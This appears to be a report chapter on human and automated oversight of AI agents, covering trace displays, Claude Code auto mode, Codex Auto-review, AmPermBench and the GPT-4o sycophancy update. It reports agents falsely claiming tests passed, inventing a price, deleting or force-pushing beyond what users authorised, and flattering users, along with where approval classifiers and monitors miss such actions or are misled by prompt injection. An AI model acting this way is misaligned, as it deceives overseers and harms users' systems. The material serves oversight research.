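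## Showing an agent's work so that people find its errors

A supervisor has to notice a mistake before correcting it. To find mistakes in finished work, the supervisor needs to know what the agent did, which sources it used, what it assumed where the request left out details, and what it looked for but didn't find. Most systems provide a full trace, a summary by the agent, or both. The trace is usually too long to check, and the summary leaves out most of what the supervisor needs.

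*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of the first problem. Five cooperating agents worked out which two cities among the birthplaces of U.S. presidents are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would spend half an hour reading them to check two city names.

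*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with logs from thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. A useful summary has to leave out most actions, so the low figure isn't a fault in itself. Some reports also made claims that no logged action supported, which is more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared server when it had only displayed the state of the repository.

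An agent's plan is no substitute for the log either, although some developers treat it as one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents did not carry out about 28% of the steps they planned. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the final report resembled the plan instead of the work. This pattern is partly due to how the researchers defined their measures, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, its report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log.

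### Three tasks for a browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web while the user can watch or take over. Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

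In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to add a pizza to an online order, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan and try again. Among the attempts that reached a result, the agent got 1 of 9 wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 on the recipe task and 10 of 12 on the aquarium task.

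These figures combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, so they don't measure how often people caught errors. The aquarium task is more informative about checking. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. One found out because the system asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

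Participants described the trace as wordy and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. Reading the trace did not always help. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A citation display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged three answers with each display, two of them wrong.

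| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification produced the most accurate judgements but took more than two minutes longer. The gap between 65% and 39% is six judgements (15 versus 9 correct out of 23). Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones.

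Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because the sequence of steps can be sensible even if the agent carried some of them out incorrectly. But participants also found it hard to judge an answer without seeing the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

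### One price comparison in two displays

The aquarium task shows why the choice of display matters. The family has two adults, a child of 5 and a child of 2, and plans four visits. The prices here are illustrative, and the agent has made two mistakes. A list of its steps might look like this:

1. Opened the aquarium's ticket page and chose a date.
2. Collected the daily prices: $35 per adult, $25 for the older child, free for the younger.
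3. Opened a travel blog and found the price of a family pass, $250.
4. Calculated the cost of four visits: 4 × (2 × $35 + $25) = $380.
5. Subtracted the pass: $380 − $250 = $130 saved.

A careful reader can spot the problem in step 3, which relies on a blog that may be out of date. Step 2 looks fine, but the agent never found a youth price and made up the $25. The same work looks different when written as a list of requirements, assumptions and evidence.

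| Item | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: daily price for adults | Met | $35 on the ticket page |
| Requirement: daily price for a child of 5 | Not found | None; the agent estimated $25 |
| Requirement: daily price for a child of 2 | Met | Free on the ticket page |
| Requirement: price of a family pass | Met | $250 (link to source) |
| Requirement: cost of four visits | Met, using the estimate | Calculation |
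| Assumption: the family lives outside Washington State | Unconfirmed | The agent left the residency box unticked |
| Assumption: every visit costs the same | Unconfirmed | The agent checked one date |

The estimate is now obvious, and the family can correct the two assumptions. But the blog is harder to notice than before, because the pass price counts as met and the reader has to open the link to see where the price came from.

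Suppose the aquarium's own pages list the pass at $280 and the older child's ticket at $20. The saving is then 4 × ($70 + $20) − $280, or $80. If Washington residents also pay $5 less for each adult ticket, the saving drops to $40. Each difference looks minor on its own, but together they remove more than two-thirds of the saving the agent reported.

Neither display would reveal a cheaper pass that the agent never looked for. If a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, the agent's list of assumptions could include "old branches include the eight on the shared server". A user who meant only the local branches could object to this, but the agent would have to show it before deleting anything.

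### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread:

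g ≈ (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / standard deviation

The calculation of g includes a small correction because the difference would otherwise be overestimated in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −41/62, or −0.67 standard deviations, which becomes −0.65 after the correction. Across all answers, participants were only 12 seconds faster with the new interface (g = −0.29).

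Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), a difference of two judgements out of 48. Judging by the study's averages, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the old interface and none with the new one. The new interface therefore did not help people find more errors, though it may have helped them find errors sooner.

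When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the higher confidence. A tick appeared whenever the agent claimed in its trace that it had met the requirement, even if the claim was false.

All these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the faster rejections runs from below −1.3 to 0.12, which includes zero. For confidence in missed errors, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Both results also compare judgements grouped by outcome, so the two averages may come from different people and tasks.

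*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on three kinds of supporting information for AI answers, used 54 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect. A study in which everyone tries both interfaces needs fewer people, but 12 is still very few. Confidence was almost identical across the larger experiment's three groups, so extra information doesn't always make people more confident.

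*HANSEL* (2026) tested a different tool that picks out evidence from a web agent's work for the user to explore. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 67.9% of trials with the tool and 60.7% without it. When the agent was right, they did so in 96.4% of trials with the tool and 89.3% without it. This is more encouraging than the Microsoft result, though participants using the tool still failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers.

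People may miss errors partly because they read the answer before the evidence. In *VArify* (2026), a study of tools for checking AI answers about food science, participants started with the answer and searched the evidence for matching terms. Some accepted the answer after checking only a few entries. In the aquarium example, someone who searches the evidence for "$250" will find it on the blog and may stop there.

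### Tests that could not reveal the defect

People can also work hard at checking and still look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks on two others. On the remaining two, the code had silent defects, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

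They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, with large differences between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Example that would reveal it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | Two classes, one starting as the other ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List attendance by class | Drops people who attend a second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
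| Report machine status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Two readings listed out of order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capital and small letters as different | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) |

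In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than rely on the automatic checks. In 40 cases, they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. In two other cases, they fixed the defect without such a targeted check.

Most failures therefore happened before participants had any useful evidence. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. Even a sensible test could miss the error. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the billing code handled cancellations correctly. A test with a refund would expose the error, because a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund should total zero, but the faulty code would give $50.

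Participants had little idea which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.5 on every task, while success rates ranged from 8% to 75%. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

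After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They interpreted the results of their extra checks better and probably targeted the checks better, though they didn't do them more often. The feedback may have helped, or they may have learned what kind of mistake to expect.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, a warning will do little good once the agent has completed another task correctly.

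Programming skill helped too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and the defects were planted, and one participant said the low stakes didn't justify more effort. People may check their own code more carefully, but they will also have much more of it to check.

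### How experts audit, monitor and steer

Skill matters partly because an expert knows what evidence a method should produce. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish between steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it after it has finished.

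In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the results fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited the procedure. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

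His example of monitoring was a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong, and an expert can see this in seconds without reading any code. He was explaining a useful check to the fieldworkers, but the team normally examined runs after they had finished, so the example shows what a good monitoring display might contain, not how often it would catch errors.

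There are also errors that the plot doesn't show. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. A reviewer would need a separate check to find this error, such as comparing one labelled movement with its original frame.

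The spatial biologists in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) also valued seeing a plot for themselves. The study collected 29 pairs of ratings, one for how convincing a plot looked and one for how confident the participant was in the result. The ratings cannot establish whether that confidence was justified.

When the team discussed steering, they considered how much method to put in the prompt. A short prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one used more tokens and so cost more. Writing out every step also takes up much of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

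A short instruction such as "calculate each fly's average first" may be a useful middle course for supervision, because it gives the reviewer a requirement to check afterwards. Whoever chooses it has to know that the individual averages matter. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and gives no error rates, but it suggests that a standard list of requirements can't replace knowledge of the field.

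### Choosing what to display

The evidence best supports putting assumptions and missing information beside the answer. People overlooked these in the full trace, and participants in both later Microsoft studies found them useful. Neither study tested assumptions separately from the rest of the display, so the size of their benefit is unknown. Linking each item to the place in the trace where it arose probably also saves time.

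Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. A claim that all tests pass would link to the test run, and the interface would mark the claim as unverified if no run existed. This suggestion follows directly from the false claims they found, but they haven't tested whether it improves people's judgement. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems point out untested requirements and help people build an example that would expose a fault, but they haven't tested whether this improves judgement either.

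*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes showing a completed unit of work as a single diff (a display of everything that changed) so that people can judge related actions together. That seems well suited to code, but a diff of the final files would not show whether an agent ran its tests.

There is little support for making traces longer or for using the agent's summary as the main record. When the agent itself marks requirements as met, people may become more confident in wrong answers. An independent program could check some requirements, such as whether a test ran. A reviewer's confidence is also not good evidence that the review was thorough.

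A better display also doesn't justify relying on one person to catch nearly every error. Even with the specification, the linked interface or *HANSEL*, people who knew their job was to check missed between about a third and a half of the wrong answers. In everyday work, reviewers would also face approval fatigue. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent or demand a rerun. Developers can test a new display by planting known errors in finished work and comparing how many of them reviewers find with the new display and with the old one.

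## Handing routine approvals to an automated reviewer

Developers can hand routine approvals to a second language model, called a classifier, so that people can focus on harder cases. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes it as a research preview that may still allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though users can choose another mode.

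### Three tiers and two checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third involves the classifier.

The first tier covers actions that only read, such as opening or searching files, and actions that the user's own rules allow. Anthropic sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would keep the classifier from checking the most dangerous commands. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply.

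The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. These also skip the classifier, because users can review them through version control and checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same exemption in version 2.1.288. A few protected locations, including Claude's own configuration, are exceptions.

Everything else is in the third tier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through the case, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower second check runs only occasionally.

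The command that deletes old branches from the shared server belongs in the third tier. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up old branches" doesn't name the shared branches, so the classifier should block the command. It should allow the command if the user lists the eight branches and asks the agent to delete them from the server.

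### What the classifier reads

In its original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and this could be an honest mistake.

The classifier also doesn't see what the agent's tools return, such as web pages or file contents. This material may contain a prompt injection, text planted to take control of the agent. A separate program scans the material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if anything looks suspicious.

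Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing context. It says that by September 2026 the classifier also received the project's written instructions and, before a command that would discard unsaved work, information about whether the repository held any.

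Delegation creates a similar difficulty. When one agent gives work to another, the instruction looks to the second agent like a user's request, even if the user never asked for that work. The classifier therefore checks the task before the agent delegates it, each action the second agent proposes, and the full list of its actions at the end.

### When the decision returns to a person

The classifier can allow or block an action, but it can't refer the decision to the user. After a block, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the limit. The agent may find one or ask the user. Anthropic also notifies the user, who can retry the blocked action with manual approval.

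Permission prompts return after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total during a session. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. In the original version, a run with no way to ask a person ended at this point. In the version Anthropic documented in September, the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working.

The classifier's mistakes come in clusters. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it would block three harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million sets of three. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, so a person who sees the prompts return should check the settings as well as the agent.

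A single hard case may therefore never reach a person. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, no prompt appears at all.

### Eight caught, two missed and twenty false alarms

Anthropic tested the original classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
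| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent proposes 5,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous in the same way as the 52 overeager ones. With both checks,

dangerous actions caught = 10 × 0.83 = 8.3

dangerous actions missed = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

false alarms = 4,990 × 0.004 = 20

The classifier blocks about 28 actions, and roughly 20 of those blocks are mistakes. Its false-positive rate is very low, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1, so most of the blocks are still false alarms. A person reviewing them would see many that looked pointless and might start overruling them without much thought.

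With the fast check alone, the same 5,000 actions would produce about 424 false alarms and 0.7 misses. The second check removes around 404 of those false alarms but lets through one additional dangerous action. If a person spent a minute on each false alarm, the second check would save almost seven hours. That is worthwhile if the extra miss takes less time than that to repair, but not if it destroys a production database.

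The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses in this example. Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast check, which could make the results look slightly better than they would on new cases.

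In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The classifier accepted this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

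### Why AmPermBench found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode for this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many items it might cover and how much harm a mistake could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task once, in an isolated container with simulated tools.

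The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 went beyond what the prompt authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a false-negative rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
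| File edits, not sent | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| **All 253 actions** | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The difference from Anthropic's 17% comes partly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items side by side. For example, two jobs may share a ticket number when the user is allowed to cancel only one of them. To tell them apart, a reviewer often needs facts about the system that appear in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't see because of Anthropic's protection against persuasion and prompt injection.

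The two studies also define a dangerous action differently. Anthropic relied on people's objections. AmPermBench uses a fixed rule that counts any action on an item outside the limits set by the ticket, the owner and the part of the system mentioned in the prompt as unsafe, even if the harm would be small. Claude Opus applied the rule to each action and agreed with a human annotator on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

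A fixed rule makes the labels consistent, but it settles some questions on which people might disagree. One prompt says that a stale job "could use attention", which under the rule counts as permission to cancel it. Anthropic tells its classifier to read "can we fix this?" as a question and not an instruction. By that standard, blocking the cancellation might be right, but AmPermBench would count the block as a false positive.

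Finally, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode never sends to the classifier. Without them, the false-negative rate is still 70.3%, so they account for only about 11 points of the 64-percentage-point gap between the two studies' results. Differences in the cases and their labels probably explain most of the rest.

Of the 51 unauthorised edits, 49 came from the task of removing stored files. The simulated storage was a list in a project file, and the agent edited the list when it couldn't find the command it expected. Editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a real storage service, so this part of the result depends heavily on the simulation. But some teams control live systems through project files, and for them an edit can do immediate harm.

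The branch task avoids this complication because the agent used only git commands, which the classifier reviews. The classifier still allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorised actions, although Anthropic gives deleting old branches as an example of what auto mode should block.

Blocking also did little to raise the share of tasks the agent completed safely, which was 32.8% in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. That is a difference of about four tasks out of 128, which could be due to chance because each prompt was run only once.

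If the ten dangerous actions in the earlier example were all like those in AmPermBench, auto mode would catch about two of them instead of eight. Anthropic's rate is the better guide to ordinary slips, while AmPermBench's is better for vague requests on systems where similar items belong to different people. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) offers a more direct test of how well a reviewer judges consent, using 40 scenarios, each in four versions with different authorisation. A reviewer that looked only at how dangerous a command seemed could not tell the versions apart.

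### Hardening and the Apollo retest

AmPermBench measured auto mode as it was in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since. The classifier now has a category of actions it should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. It also has explicit rules about which data may go where, and information about whether a repository is public or private. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

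Some of these changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it again, adding attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

The classifier caught about half of these new attacks that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the new and shared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the new attacks is stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted the classifier to the attacks it had already seen. Anthropic reported these figures without a false-positive rate for the retest, so they don't show whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless work.

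The retest also measured something different from AmPermBench. Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, whereas the agent in AmPermBench was trying to help but misjudged the limits of a request. Better detection of data theft may not help the user who meant only the local branches. The same caution applies to the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, because there was little doubt about consent in that experiment.

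### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands without approval. It must ask permission to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach the network. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

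| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Reading, and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning excluded |
| Tool results | Removed, apart from selected facts | Relevant results included |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
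| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Limit on repeated refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

The error rates don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI wrote its overeager cases for the test, whereas Anthropic's came from real sessions. To get its 0.9%, OpenAI also counted denials of requests that users had approved as errors. Since people approve many requests without reading them, some of those denials may have been right, and some of the reviewer's approvals may have been wrong.

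The two companies made opposite choices about what evidence the reviewer sees. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that its reviewer receives relevant tool results and can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. For example, it could in principle look up who owns a branch before deciding. But it also reads more text that an attacker or a mistaken agent may have influenced. Trębacz and colleagues don't regard the reviewer as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and they report that testers misled it into approving some commands.

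Codex also explains each denial to the main agent, while Claude Code now usually returns only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. A user who disagrees with Codex's reviewer can approve one retry of the exact action it denied. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can still refuse if the policy forbids that kind of action.

Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well both products resist prompt injection, using 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence for comparing the two reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models even without permission checks. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of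 Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

### What people still decide

People have to supply the policy that an automated reviewer applies. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier by default trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it. An organisation can add its own trusted services, list actions to block and write exceptions in ordinary language. For example, it might allow agents to deploy to a test system that resets every night but forbid changes to production settings outside the normal review process.

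Users can override some of these rules by specifically requesting the action. For limits with no exceptions, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier. An ask rule always produces a permission prompt, even in auto mode.

Organisations also need to check the defaults when they change. Before version 2.1.203, auto mode blocked direct pushes to a repository's default branch, which usually holds the main copy of the code. From version 2.1.211, it allows them unless the pushed content breaks another rule. A team that wants a person to approve every push now has to add an ask rule.

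People also have to resolve unclear consent, because only the user knows which branches "old branches" meant. Auto mode makes this harder because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Users can compensate by naming the branches or by telling the agent not to touch the shared server. The classifier treats an instruction like that as a reason to block matching actions. However, Claude Code may drop the instruction when it condenses a long conversation, so a lasting limit belongs in a rule.

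Developers could also have the classifier refer doubtful cases to the user. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation of high-risk actions instead of refusing them. Because the classifier identified the danger in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it could trigger a prompt whenever an action is dangerous and the user hasn't specifically requested it. These prompts would need careful limits, because the fast check flags about 430 of the 5,000 actions in the earlier example, and a prompt for each would bring back the fatigue that auto mode is meant to relieve.

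High-stakes changes still need careful human review, as Anthropic acknowledges. An organisation can use ask rules for production deployments, database migrations and changes to access rights, and leave routine commands to the classifier.

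## Keeping supervision and reward up to date after release

Rewards, permissions and automated reviewers that work well at release can work less well later. Developers update the model, users hand over longer tasks and check them less closely, and people change their minds about what good work looks like. Developers have to keep checking what agents do and correct whichever of these has stopped working.

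### A repeated cycle of checks

Developers repeatedly sample what agents have done and look for departures from what people wanted. They decide what caused each departure, change the part responsible and test again.

Complaints alone make a poor sample, because users can only complain about problems they notice. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a better routine for an LLM judge that reviews the explanations a recommendation service shows its users. Each week, people evaluate about 300 explanations, drawn in fixed proportions from those the service showed unchanged, showed after revision, or dropped. The sample is weighted toward newer items, where the judge is most likely to make mistakes. A comparable sample for a coding agent would have to include actions that the automated reviewer allowed, because any problems it missed are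 among them.

If an agent oversteps in 1% of sessions, a random sample of 300 sessions has a 95% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it oversteps in 0.1% of sessions, the chance is 26%. Developers looking for rare but serious mistakes should therefore sample deletions, payments and changes to shared systems more heavily than file edits.

If the sample includes a case where an agent deleted shared branches when the user meant only the local ones, developers can test for three possible causes.

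| Possible cause | Test | What to change if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Does the agent leave the shared branches alone when the request names the local ones? | Add the limit to the project's instructions |
| Permissions | Could the agent delete shared branches without anyone's approval? | Deny the command or require approval |
| Reward | Does this trace score higher than one in which the agent asks first? | Correct the criterion, its weight or the judge, then retrain |

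The answer may be yes to all three. If the reward already favours asking, the policy has either failed to learn this or misgeneralised, and new weights may not help. A permission change takes effect at once, so it makes sense to start there when the agent can do damage, but it doesn't change the agent's tendency. After any change, developers should rerun the original case along with the usual checks for side effects, and keep that case as a test for later versions.

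### From approving actions to interrupting them

People supervise the same product differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code sessions from users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

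These two trends fit a move from approval to monitoring. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt than users who let the agent run and have to step in while it works. Anthropic also gives other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing a setting they disliked. People who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

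Even if users did start monitoring, the interruption rate, like the approval rate for permission prompts, doesn't show whether they caught errors. Researchers would also need to examine the turns that nobody interrupted.

The reasons users interrupt an agent don't separate caught mistakes from ordinary guidance either. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help, and in 5%, the user changed the requirements.

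Short and long turns are both hard to monitor. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a deletion could finish before anyone had read what the agent was doing. The 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch closely for that long. Developers could measure how often people catch unauthorised changes by planting a harmless imitation of one partway through a turn, as they can with permission prompts.

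Some supervision came from the agent's own questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not ask these questions at the right moments. Anthropic collected these figures before auto mode became the default, so the rates of both questions and interruptions need to be measured again.

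Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build their own agents, and about 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

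Developers can also introduce a fault by changing the reward. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

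OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes, including the new signal and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

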